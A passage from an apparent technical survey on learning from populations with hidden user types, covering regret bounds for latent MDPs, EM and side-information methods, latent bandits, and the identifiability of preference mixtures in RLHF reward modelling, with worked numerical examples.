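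Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, improved the bound. They limit the total reward in an episode to 1, and on that scale the 2021 regret bound is √(M · S² · A · H · K). Theirs is

√(Var · M · Γ · S · A · K) + M · S² · A,

up to logarithms. Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any state-action pair, and Var is the largest variance of the total reward under any deterministic policy. The episode length H now appears only inside logarithms. In a maze with 100 squares, four possible next squares from each and 100 steps per episode, the main term requires 2,500 times fewer episodes than the 2021 bound. If the process is a single deterministic MDP, Var is zero and the regret stays constant up to logarithms.

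Zhou and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret of order √(V · M · S · A · K) for processes whose variance is at most about V. Regret must therefore grow with the number of types even with labels, because the learner has M processes to estimate and each episode provides data on only one of them.

All these results require labels that capture everything users of one type have in common. A survey answer may be too coarse and give several types the same label. An operator can check for this by testing whether, among users with the same label, a user's earlier rewards help predict the reward for a given action in a given state. They shouldn't if the label is the full type. A test that uses one earlier reward at a time would still miss types that differ only in higher moments, as in the parity population.

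### Types that differ at every step

Without labels, the agent can infer the type from the episode if the types differ enough. The strongest form of this assumption is that, at every state-action pair, the distributions of what the agent observes differ by at least δ between any two types. The reward-only hard cases violate this assumption because all types respond in the same way to a wrong action.

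Under this assumption, every step provides some evidence, whatever the agent does. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* measures δ by total variation distance and bounds the probability of naming the wrong type after W steps by

M · exp(−δ² (W − 1) / 2),

if the agent knows the model. With four types, an error of 1% takes at most 49 steps for δ = 0.5, 301 steps for δ = 0.2 and 1,200 steps for δ = 0.1. Halving the difference between types makes the necessary episode about four times as long.

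At the start, however, the learner has no model to label the episodes with, and it needs labelled episodes to estimate one. Kwon and colleagues combined L-UCRL with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method that alternates between labelling the data and estimating the model. After each episode, the learner uses its current model to compute a belief over types. If the belief in type 1 is 0.9, each step of the episode adds 0.9 to type 1's counts, and the other types share the remaining 0.1. The algorithm also mixes a small constant into every probability so that one surprising observation can't rule out a type.

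Kwon and colleagues proved that this method has the same order of regret as learning with revealed types if episodes are long enough and the starting model is accurate enough. The required length grows as 1/δ⁴ times logarithmic factors. They measure δ by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. With 15 states and δ = 0.5, the conditions require starting probabilities accurate to about 0.0001 and episodes of about 2,250 steps multiplied by a further logarithm and an unspecified constant. These conditions are sufficient, but the method can work under much milder ones.

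Their simulations show this on random problems with M = 7 types, S = 15 states, A = 3 actions and H = 30 steps, in which most state-action pairs gave no reward. For planning, they used a heuristic that weights each type's own action values by the current belief, and they averaged the errors over ten runs. When the learner received the true type after each episode, it converged to the optimal policy. With EM and a good starting model, it did equally well. With a poor starting model, EM settled on a wrong model that small changes could not improve, and the resulting policy was suboptimal.

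In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues varied δ and the episode length but always started EM from a good initial estimate. With smaller differences or shorter episodes, the estimated model took longer to approach the true one, but the policy improved steadily in every case. They conjecture that a good policy requires only accurate predictions of episodes, not accurate parameters for each type. Their later analysis of EM² for reward-mixing MDPs supports this.

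### Finding a good starting model

To get a starting model from unlabelled data, Kwon and colleagues first learn a predictive state representation (PSR). This describes a process by the probabilities of short experiments, called tests, instead of by its hidden types. For example, a test may ask how likely a user is to click and move to page 4 if the agent shows article a now. The method has three stages:

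1. Run many short episodes and estimate how the outcomes of tests depend on what happened just before them.
2. Run longer episodes, at the end of which the history almost determines the type. The PSR's predictions for the next step then fall into M clusters, at least δ apart.
3. Match the clusters at different states, so that "cluster 1" refers to the same type everywhere, and build a model for each type.

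In addition to separation, this method requires that, at every state, no type's test probabilities are a weighted sum of the other types' probabilities. If type 2 responds to every short test like an equal mix of types 1 and 3, the first stage can't distinguish the three types. The operator must also know in advance an exploration policy that reaches every state near the end of an episode with every type, and the states must be sufficiently connected for the third stage to work.

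In their third experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested this method on problems with M = 3, S = 7 and A = 2, where the types differed only in their transitions. The learner used 10⁶ episodes of four steps for the PSR and another 5,000 episodes of 20, 40 or 80 steps for the clustering. It found a good starting model when the types differed enough but failed when δ was below 0.2. As the types became more alike, their test probabilities came close to being weighted sums of one another, so estimation errors had a large effect. This caused more of the failures than difficulty in recognising the type, which longer episodes make easier. Reducing the estimation errors requires more short episodes.

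A million episodes is a lot for a process with only 14 state-action pairs and three types. The designer may find it easier to label a few hundred users by interview and start EM from those labels, although neither the theorem nor the simulations show how many labels would be enough.

### How long the episodes must be

In 2021 Kwon and colleagues didn't know whether separation alone was enough for learning with a polynomial number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* proves that it is, without a starting model or any condition on tests. Episodes must have at least

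(10 · log(MS / (εδ)) + C) / δ²

steps, where C is a constant. The paper's algorithm is another version of OMLE. In each round, it picks the model and policy that promise the highest reward among the models that still fit the data, on condition that the policy would reveal the type within the first W steps. It then plays an exploratory version of that policy.

With four types, ten states, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 270 steps, plus 4C. If the total reward is at most 1, the number of episodes is on the order of M² · S⁴ · A² · H⁴ / ε², up to logarithmic factors. With five actions and 270 steps, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ episodes. The proven bound is polynomial but still far too large to plan with.

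The paper also shows that episodes can't be much shorter. If they have fewer than a constant times log(M/ε)/δ² steps, no algorithm can learn every separated population with a number of episodes polynomial in the problem's parameters. The proof starts from a hard case without separation and adds an observation at every step, such as the roll of a die. It replaces each original type with many copies that have differently biased dice. Any two copies differ by at least δ at every step, so the new population is separated. But the proof again uses moment matching, choosing the biases so that the copies of one original type, taken together, produce each sequence of H rolls with nearly the same probability as the copies of another. The agent can therefore use the rolls to identify the original type only in longer episodes.

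Even an episode that determines the type with certainty may be too short to learn from efficiently. Suppose any ten-step sequence of states and actions is possible under only one type. The learner still doesn't know which sequences belong to which type, so it can't use them as labels. With 20 steps per episode, it can learn from a polynomial number of episodes, because the first ten steps identify the type and the rest show how that type behaves. With only ten steps per episode, ten types and ten actions, learning can take on the order of 10⁹ episodes.

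The main theorem requires types to become distinguishable over time under every policy, but they need not differ at every state-action pair. A further result requires them to become distinguishable only under an optimal policy and under one exploration policy that the operator knows in advance. The exploration policy must also make any mix of types distinguishable from a single MDP. Under these conditions, the bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴.

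Longer episodes don't make planning easier. Even if the learner knows the model exactly, approximating the optimal value for separated types is NP-hard. The paper gives a planner that uses the full history for the first W steps, then follows the policy for the most likely type. Its running time contains the factor (SA)^(2 log(M/ε)/δ²), which is about 10⁵⁰ for four types, 50 state-action pairs, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Under a standard assumption about computation, no general planner can be much faster, so a real service would need a heuristic like the one in the simulations.

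An operator can check for separation by splitting long episodes in half and inferring the type from each half. If the types are well separated and the model is right, the two inferred types should nearly always match. The operator can also run EM from several starting points. If this produces very different models with similar fits, that suggests the data don't separate the types. High confidence in a user's type is weaker evidence of separation, since a wrong model can also produce high confidence.

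### A hint before the episode

Some services know a little about each user in advance, such as the device they use or the link that brought them to the site. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, asked how weak such a signal can be and still help. They say a signal has strength α if any change of size x in the mix of types changes the distribution of signals by at least αx, with both changes measured in total variation distance. If 60% of type 1 users and 40% of type 2 users have a phone, then α is 0.2. A signal that always reveals the type has α = 1. With M types, a signal needs at least M possible values for α to be above 0. A yes-or-no signal can't work for three types, because some mix of two of them gives the same proportion of yeses as the third.

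A weak signal helps because the learner can compare users with different signals. Suppose the two types are equally common, and type 1 clicks an article with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. Phone users then click it with probability 0.58 and other users with probability 0.42. A learner that knows how the signal relates to the types can divide the gap of 0.16 by α = 0.2 to find that the types' click rates differ by 0.8. It can do this after showing each user the article only once, which would be impossible without a signal. But dividing by α also multiplies any error in the estimated gap by 1/α, here five.

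The algorithm in the 2023 paper doesn't know the relation between signals and types in advance. It fits this relation together with the rest of the model by maximum likelihood, using data from policies that ignore the signal. These are called blind policies. Exploration continues until no blind policy is likely to reach a history that the data cover poorly. The learner then computes the best policy that does use the signal. Kwon and colleagues prove that this policy is epsilon-optimal after about

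M⁸ · H⁴ · S · A / (α⁶ · ε²)

episodes, times logarithmic factors that include the logarithm of the number of candidate models. For two types, ten states, five actions, ten steps and α = 0.2, that is about 2 × 10¹²/ε² before the logarithmic factors. The dependence on M is polynomial, but halving α multiplies the bound by 64.

The signal also doesn't reduce regret over K episodes to the usual order of √K. Kwon and colleagues prove that for some populations, regret must grow as K^(2/3) unless K reaches the exponential number of episodes needed without the signal. With a million users, one per episode, and ignoring other factors, K^(2/3) is 10,000 while √K is 1,000.

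In these populations, at least a quarter of users give a signal with no information about which hard-to-learn type they have. To serve them well, the agent must find a hidden sequence of actions, which would take exponentially many episodes if it learned only from them. It can learn the sequence much faster from users with an informative signal, but it already knows a good action for those users, so each experiment on one of them loses a large, fixed amount of reward. Learning the sequence to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² such experiments, and stopping at that accuracy loses about ε on each remaining user. Over K users, the total loss is about 1/ε² + Kε, which is smallest when ε is about K^(−1/3) and is then about K^(2/3).

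The method assumes that the signal is related to behaviour only through the type. If phone users avoid long articles because their screens are small, the model may treat an effect of the device as a difference in preferences. An operator can check for this by testing whether the signal still predicts rewards among users with the same inferred type. If behaviour hardly varies with the signal, α is probably too small for the signal to be useful.

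### Features that predict a hidden group

A service may have a list of features for each user instead of a single signal. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Latent Heterogeneity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a shop that offers each customer one coupon. Each customer belongs to one of two hidden groups, and the probability of belonging to each is a logistic function of the customer's features. Within a group, the expected payment is a linear function of the customer's and the coupon's features. After an initial phase of random offers, their algorithm works in phases that double in length. At the start of each phase, it runs EM on the previous phase's data to estimate the two groups' coefficients. It then assigns each new customer to the more likely group and offers the coupon that looks best for that group.

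The algorithm sees only one response per customer, so it can't use correlations between a customer's rewards. It relies instead on the assumed forms of the model. An operator can test these assumptions by giving a few customers a second offer and checking whether the model correctly predicts how often the two responses occur together.

Chen and colleagues measure regret against two benchmark shops. The first knows every customer's true group, and regret against it grows in proportion to the number of customers because features can't fully determine the group. The second knows all the coefficients but must guess the group from the features, and regret against it grows more slowly than the number of customers. They also show that algorithms that ignore the groups lose a constant amount per customer on average.

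A shop can sometimes do better than the second benchmark. Suppose a customer has a 60% chance of being in group 1. Coupon a earns 10 from group 1 and nothing from group 2, while coupon b earns 9 from group 1 and 20 from group 2. Under the benchmark, the shop offers coupon a, which is best for the more likely group, and earns 6 on average. Coupon b would earn 13.4. A designer who uses this method should therefore weigh each group's payments by its probability instead of acting on the most likely group.

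### Users who return

If the operator can link a person's visits, it can treat them as one long episode. Twenty visits of five pages give 100 steps, which may be enough to identify the type when a single visit is not. This works only if the person's type stays the same between visits.

*Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (Miao, Shahbaba and Qu, 2025) presents a method that learns from long, already collected records of identified people, such as users of a health app. Each person has a short list of hidden numbers that enters both their policy and the estimate of its value, and all people share the rest of the model. A penalty pulls the hidden numbers of similar people towards common centres, so that people in the same group get similar policies. The method scores each policy by its lowest plausible value, to avoid relying on choices that the data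 cover poorly.

The average loss shrinks at nearly 1/√n, where n is the total number of recorded steps from all people. The method would achieve the same rate if the groups were known in advance. The main assumption is that the data from each group cover what the recommended policies would do. This is much weaker than requiring full data on every person, because one person need not have tried a treatment if others in the same group have. But the theorem guarantees only that some local solution of the fitting problem reaches this rate, not that an optimiser will find it.

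The approach fails if people change, or if nobody in a group has tried the recommended action. An operator can detect change by fitting a person's early records and testing the predictions on later ones. The operator can detect missing data by counting how often each group's records include the actions the policy recommends for that group.

### Types known in advance

A designer may also learn the types from earlier users and then only have to recognise which type a new user has. The simplest version is the latent bandit, in which one user faces the same choice among A actions for T rounds and the algorithm is given the reward distribution for each of the M types. In each round, the algorithm mTS samples a type according to its current probabilities, plays the best action for that type and updates the probabilities. Its worst-case regret is of order √(M · T · log T), compared with √(A · T)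 for an algorithm without information about types. The bound for mTS is much lower when there are, for example, 300 films and five types of viewer.

In a latent bandit, all users of a type have the same average reward for each action. Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, point out that two patients may rank treatments in the same order but rate their symptoms on different scales. They therefore assume only that the algorithm is given each type's ranking of the actions.

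For each type, the lpbTS algorithm estimates the user's average rating of each action by finding the closest fit to the observed ratings that follows the type's preference order. Suppose that a type prefers a to b to c, but after four plays of each action the user's average ratings are 3 for a, 5 for b and 1 for c. The best fit that follows this order gives a and b a rating of 4 each. A type that prefers b to a to c fits the averages exactly. If the noise variance is 1, the first type's likelihood is about 2% of the second's. The algorithm draws a type with probability proportional to its likelihood and plays that type's favourite action.

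The proven guarantee is for a simpler method, which discards every action that isn't any type's favourite and runs a standard bandit algorithm on the rest. Its regret is of order √(min(A, M) · T). Mwai and colleagues expect a similar bound for lpbTS but do not prove one. In their simulations, lpbTS did far better than the simpler method, because ratings of one action also give evidence about the order of the others.

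Mwai and colleagues compared lpbTS with mTS on simulated users with five types, ten actions and 200 rounds. When all users of a type had the same rating scale, the two did about equally well, though mTS converged somewhat faster. When the scales varied, lpbTS did better because mTS treated differences in scale as differences in type. A test based on the MovieLens film ratings, with 100 users and 300 films to choose from in each round, gave similar results. An ordering learned from data worked nearly as well as the true one, though it introduced some bias, especially when users' scales differed.

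These tests favour the method in two ways. In the MovieLens test, the simulated viewers in a cluster were built to share one ordering, so the test can't show whether real viewers do. The purely simulated types had random orderings, which are easy to tell apart. Two random orderings of ten actions have only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of differing just by a swap of two actions. Real groups of people may agree about most actions and differ about a few, which would make their types harder to distinguish. If a user's ratings fit every known ordering badly, the list of types is probably incomplete, and the operator should fall back on an algorithm that tries all the actions.

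### The options compared

| Assumption | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The operator learns the type after each episode | Regret of order HS√(MAN); the number of episodes grows in proportion to M | Earlier rewards help to predict later ones among users with the same label |
| Types differ by δ at every state-action pair | Episodes of at least about log(M/ε)/δ² steps; EM also needs a good starting model | Two halves of an episode suggest different types; different starting points give different models |
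| A signal of strength α comes before the episode | About M⁸H⁴SA/(α⁶ε²) episodes; regret of order K^(2/3) | Behaviour hardly varies with the signal, or the signal still predicts rewards within an inferred type |
| Features predict the group, and rewards are linear within it | A constant average loss from wrong guesses about the group | The model mispredicts how two responses from one customer go together |
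| The operator has long records of identified people | Average loss of nearly 1/√n for n recorded steps | Early records mispredict later ones; a group's data lack the recommended actions |
| The operator knows each type's ordering of actions | Regret of order √(min(A, M) · T) per user, after the cost of learning the orderings | A user's ratings fit none of the orderings |

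## What comparisons from unlabelled people can reveal

So far the learner has seen a reward for every action. Developers who train language models usually see only which of two answers to the same question a person picks. People still differ in what they want from an answer, so they still have hidden types, but now their rewards are hidden too. If the data doesn't show who made each choice, the learner in effect has one choice per person.

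### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, which people find easier than writing an ideal answer, and use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

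The reward model relies on a formula that links choices to rewards, the Bradley–Terry model. If a person's rewards for answers X and Y are r(X) and r(Y), the person picks X with probability

σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

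Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It normally fits one reward function to everyone's choices, which assumes there is only one type. The fitted model therefore represents disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion.

Suppose that half the people give answers X, Y and Z rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half like all three equally. In the pooled data, X beats Y with probability (0.88 + 0.50)/2 = 0.69, and Y beats Z equally often. A single reward function that fits these two figures must have a gap of 0.80 between X and Y and between Y and Z, so it predicts that X beats Z with probability 0.83. The true probability is (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74, so no single reward function fits all three figures. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a single Bradley–Terry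 model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. The fitted gap of 0.80 is also smaller than the average gap of 1, so pooled training does not optimise the average reward.

### One answer per person

Two populations here correspond to the opposed types and coin flippers from the start of the report. In the first, half the people always prefer X to Y and the other half always prefer Y. In the second, everybody picks at random. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split 50/50, however many people answer.

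If each person answers the same question twice, everyone in the first population repeats their choice, while only half do in the second. Asking a very small number of people twice is therefore enough to tell the two populations apart, which is impossible with any number of single answers.

The number of linked answers per person therefore plays the same role as the episode length H. With H = 1, the learner can estimate only moments of degree one, which are the same in both populations, so no amount of such data can separate them. In the hard cases of earlier sections, data that would separate two populations did exist, but finding them took exponentially many episodes.

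Datasets that record several people's votes on the same pair of answers still have this limitation. A 50/50 vote shows that people are split on that pair, but not whether those who voted together will do so again on the next pair. A service needs both pieces of information to adapt to each user.

Asking the same question twice has a weakness with human subjects, because people remember what they said. Someone who picked at random the first time may repeat the choice to appear consistent, and would then seem to have a firm preference. A designer can instead ask different questions that draw on the same preference, but must then estimate how the questions are related.

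### Why the average reward stays out of reach

A developer who doesn't need to know the types may want only the average reward of each answer across the population. Single comparisons of two answers don't determine this either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this for two equally common types and two answers, a and b. For any algorithm and any error bound, there is a population for which the algorithm's estimate of the average rewards is off by more than that bound, even if the algorithm is given the exact share of people who pick a. A constant added to both rewards doesn't count as error.

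The proof uses two populations in which a wins one comparison in three. In the first, both types prefer b by log 2, about 0.69, so each picks a with probability 1/3. In the second, type 1 prefers b by log κ, for a large κ, and type 2 slightly prefers a. With κ = 1,000, type 1 picks a with probability 0.001 and type 2 with probability 0.666, which again average to 1/3, but the average preference for b is now 3.1. Raising κ to a million, with a small adjustment for type 2, raises the average preference to 6.6, while a still wins one comparison in three. An algorithm given these unlabelled comparisons has to produce the same estimate for all these populations.

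The developer can't even be sure which of two answers has the higher average reward. Suppose 40% of people pick X over Y. If everyone picks X with probability 0.4, the average reward of Y is higher by 0.41. But if a third of the people pick X with probability 0.99 and the rest with probability 0.105, 40% still pick X overall, yet the average reward of X is higher by 0.10 because the minority's preference is so strong. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result that a learner without information about the annotators (the people who make the comparisons) cannot learn how the answers rank by average reward.

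Linking answers solves only part of this problem. Two answers per person would distinguish the first of Procaccia and colleagues' populations from the others, since a person picks a both times with probability 0.11 in the first and about 0.22 in the rest. Distinguishing κ = 1,000 from κ = 1,000,000 is much harder. Type 1 picks a once in a thousand comparisons in the first case and once in a million in the second, so the learner needs thousands of answers from people of that type to see any difference. The same is true when there is only one type. Choices measure strong preferences poorly, because a person who nearly always picks b can hardly pick it more often if they like it more.

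### When a larger set of answers helps

These impossibility results concern a single pair of answers. With more answers, the Bradley–Terry model implies relations between the win rates, and a mixture of types breaks them in a recognisable pattern, as X, Y and Z did above. A learner that assumes each type follows the model can use this pattern to work out the types, even from one comparison per person.

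*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this works for two types and at least five answers, with exceptions. Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. Five answers form 10 pairs, so the data give 10 win rates. There are 9 unknowns: four reward differences for each type, and the share of type 1. With four answers, there are only 6 win rates for 7 unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check one population with two types and five answers. No other population has the same win rates, except the same one with the names of the types swapped. They then proved that the same holds for almost every other population.

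"Almost every" means here that the exceptions have measure zero, so a population drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. Statisticians call this generic identifiability. Strict identifiability allows no exceptions, and Zhao and Xia (2019) had already shown in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that it never holds for pairwise comparisons when there are two or more types.

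Developers might meet one kind of exception, in which one answer is contentious and everybody likes all the others equally. Suppose half the people pick the contentious answer over any other with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50/50, however many answers there are, and the data look like those from people who choose at random.

The other answers will never be exactly equal in practice, but if they are nearly equal, detecting the two types takes many comparisons. Suppose everybody likes Y more than Z by 0.1, and Y splits evenly with the contentious answer. A single-type model then predicts that the contentious answer beats Z in 52.5% of comparisons, while the true figure is 50.9%. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 1,000 comparisons, or 100,000 if Y is better than Z by only 0.01. The theorem assumes exact win rates and gives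 no number of comparisons, so it doesn't show that a developer with a finite dataset can find the two types.

### Richer answers from each person

Asking people to rank several answers is a natural way to obtain linked choices. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a person picks each answer first with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, then picks the second by the same rule from the answers that remain, and so on. A ranking of m answers therefore contains m − 1 successive choices by one person.

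In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) studied how many answers people must rank before the rankings determine the types. For k types, 2k − 1 answers or fewer are never enough for strict identifiability. Four answers are enough for two types, and they conjecture that 2k answers are enough for larger k. Generic identifiability requires far fewer. With m answers, where m is at least six, it holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types (the brackets mean rounding down, and ! is the factorial). Ten answers are therefore enough for almost every population of up to 24 types, although strict identifiability with ten answers fails at six types.

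This matters for work that treats fitted types as real groups. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election, using rankings of five candidates. Strict identifiability of four types requires at least eight candidates, and the generic identifiability result applies only with six or more, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

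Zhao and Xia extended the results to people who rank only some of the answers or only name a favourite. The table lists the results for two types when the learner knows the exact probability of every response.

| What each person supplies | Can the data determine two types? |
|---|---|
| One comparison, with only two answers in existence | No |
| One comparison, from a pool of five or more answers | Yes, with exceptions of measure zero |
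| A ranking of three answers | Not for every population |
| A ranking of four answers | Yes |
| A favourite from a set of two, three or four answers, with all such sets in use | Yes |

The last row is surprising because each person makes only one choice. The method works because sets of different sizes overlap. Suppose 30% of people pick b from the set {b, c, d}, and in a separate sample 20% pick b from {a, b, c, d}. The 10 percentage points that b loses when a is added are the people who would rank a first and b second. The learner can therefore estimate how common that pair of first and second choices is without asking anyone for both. This assumes that adding an answer never changes how a person orders the others. If a makes b look better by comparison, as marketers intend when they add a poor third option to a menu, the subtraction gives the wrong figure.

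A developer could apply this with little extra work by showing some people three or four answers instead of two. The proof covers two types, and Zhao and Xia leave open whether strict identifiability holds for three or more.

### Recording who answered

The most direct remedy is to keep an identifier for each annotator, so that the learner knows which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues study how this helps direct alignment methods, which train the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The best known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO).

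In their first setting, every comparison comes with a second one by the same person. They derive a first-order correction to DPO that brings it closer to the average reward, reducing the error without removing it. In the population with X, Y and Z, the reward difference between X and Y is 2 for half the people and 0 for the rest, so its average and variance are both 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons gives an estimate of 0.80 for the average. To a first approximation, the error depends on the variance, and a learner that knew the variance could correct the estimate to about 1.03. Two answers from each person carry information about the variance, because the more people differ from one another, the more often one person's two answers agree. The approximation gets worse as the types move further apart.

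In Shirali and colleagues' second setting, a person of every type judges every comparison. Their training objective uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and it leads to the best policy for the average reward as the data grow. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these comparisons reveal the average of the types' reward differences. Suppose two equally common types pick X over Y with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Both pick X with probability 0.18 and both pick Y with probability 0.08, a ratio of 2.25. This ratio is the product of the two types' odds, 9 and 0.25, so its logarithm is the sum of their reward differences. Half of that, 0.41, is the average.

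To get this guarantee, the learner discards the other 74% of the comparisons, and the discarded share grows with the number of types. If ten types are each evenly divided on a pair, all ten agree in only one of every 512 comparisons on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct training objective with the same guarantee can use the comparisons on which types disagree. They conclude that a developer who wants both the guarantee and efficient use of data has to train separate reward models for different people, which requires more training and storage.

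### Anchor labels

Another remedy adds a coarse grade for individual answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model in which the reward for an answer varies from one judgement to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and both can differ between answers. X then beats Y with probability

Φ( (r_X − r_Y) / √(s_X² + s_Y²) ),

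where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean.

Fang and colleagues therefore add two anchor labels per answer, which state whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds. Then

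s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so s = 1 and r = 0. If the figures for a second answer are 69% and 31%, then s = 2 and r is still 0. The second answer is just as good on average but divides opinion more. Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors always determine both r and s. They also prove how fast the estimates converge, assuming that r and s are smooth, bounded functions of the answer's features and that the graded answers come from the same distribution as the compared ones.

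Much of this depends on assuming a normal distribution. The distribution is symmetric, so under this model the answer that wins most comparisons always has the higher mean. In the earlier example, where 40% of people pick X but a minority likes it very strongly, the model would wrongly rank Y higher. The model also draws the rewards for the two answers independently, so s does not distinguish people who differ from one another from people who are individually undecided. Anchors measure how much judgements of one answer vary, but not whether the same people take the same side each time.

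The proof also requires the labels to reflect the same varying judgements as the comparisons. Existing datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. With these labels, their method did better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided opinions, both in predicting preferences and in later training. But a single score from a machine judge contains no disagreement between people, so these results do not show that the fitted s measures that disagreement.

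### Models of annotator reliability

A third approach attributes disagreement to differences in care or expertise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that everybody shares one reward function, multiplied by a scale that depends on what is known about the annotator, such as age or education. If answer X's reward is 1 higher than answer Y's, an annotator whose scale is 2 picks X with probability 0.88, and one whose scale is 0.5 picks it with probability 0.62. At a scale of −1 the probability is 0.27, so that annotator tends to pick the worse answer.

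Both the reward and the scale are linear in known features, and part of the scale must be known in advance, because otherwise the learner could reverse the sign of both functions and fit the data equally well. Liu, Lu and Sun's algorithm alternates between improving the reward and improving the scale. They prove that it converges to the right values if it starts close enough to them, the annotators and answers are varied enough, and the two sets of parameters do not interact too strongly. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards, so a system that generates several answers can pick the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence limit. The expected loss from this choice, compared with the best one, shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons.

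The method is designed for people who share a goal but pursue it with different skill. If two groups want opposite things, it gives one group a negative scale and so treats that group's values as errors. Which group this is can depend on the part of the scale that is fixed in advance. Suppose the scale is 1 + γ · g, where g is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The first group has a scale of 1 by assumption, so the fitted reward is that group's reward, and γ = −2 gives the second group a scale of −1. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 reverses the fitted reward but fits the data equally well. A developer who finds a large group with a negative scale should therefore check whether its members are careless or disagree with the others.

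### Acting when the data leave several possibilities

If the developer can't collect more data, they may still be able to limit the damage. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all the reward functions that fit the feedback (the feasible set) and choose the action whose worst loss over this set is smallest. That worst loss also measures how much harm the missing information could do. They assume a single unknown reward, but the same reasoning applies to a population's average reward.

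When 40% of people pick X and there is no limit on how strongly people can feel, the average difference between X and Y could be any number. If the developer assumes that nobody picks either answer with probability above 0.99, the average advantage of X must lie between −1.66 and 0.15, whatever the number of types. Choosing Y therefore risks a loss of at most 0.15, while choosing X risks a loss of up to 1.66. Y is the safer choice, although the data still don't show which answer has the higher average reward. If the vote were closer to 50/50, the two risks would be nearly equal, and the developer would need better data.

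### Which results about episodes apply

Some theorems about reward-mixing MDPs apply directly to comparisons. An episode is one person's session of H comparisons, an action is the pair of answers to show, and the reward is 1 if the person picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. If the person's type stays fixed and their choices are independent given the type, this is a reward-mixing MDP whose transitions the designer already knows.

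Three results follow directly for such sessions:

- If two populations agree on all moments up to degree H, no learner can tell them apart from sessions of H comparisons. The 50/50 example is the case H = 1.
- For M types, moments up to degree 2M − 1 predict the answers in sessions of any length. Three linked answers per person are therefore enough for two types and nine for five types, provided the sessions cover all the necessary combinations of questions.
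- Finding the best way to choose questions can take exponentially many sessions. The parity construction still works if its probabilities of 0 and 1 become 0.01 and 0.99, which the Bradley–Terry model allows, because all deviations from 1/2 shrink by the same factor and still cancel.

The third result requires pairs that share no answers, so that the designer of the hard case can set each probability freely. When pairs share answers, the Bradley–Terry model links their probabilities, and a learner may be able to use this. The result also requires that the learner see only a few comparisons from each person. If everyone judges every pair, the learner has full feedback, and a polynomial number of people is enough.

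The guarantee for EM² also applies, but only to the observed reward, which is the number of times people pick the first answer, and not to the average of the hidden rewards. The proof uses the fact that two populations with nearly the same data give every policy nearly the same value, which is true when the rewards are part of the data and lie between −1 and 1. Hidden rewards are not part of the data and can lie outside that range. In the populations with κ = 1,000 and κ = 1,000,000, the distributions of ten-comparison sessions differ by at most about 0.01 in total variation, yet the average preference for b is 3.1 in one and 6.6 in the other.

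The exponential lower bound is only an analogy for ordinary RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem in which the model gives one response. A policy that gives one response has no sequence of actions in which a reward could be hidden, so the theorem does not show that RLHF needs exponentially many comparisons when people differ.

Two types need a ranking of four answers, which contains three successive choices, and the 2M − 1 in the theorems on episodes is also three when M = 2. Both proofs compare two populations of M types each, so they have to rule out cancellation among 2M types. But the ranking theorems concern whether unlimited data determine the types, while the episode theorems concern how many episodes a good policy requires, and neither result can be derived from the other.

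## What a shared policy should maximise

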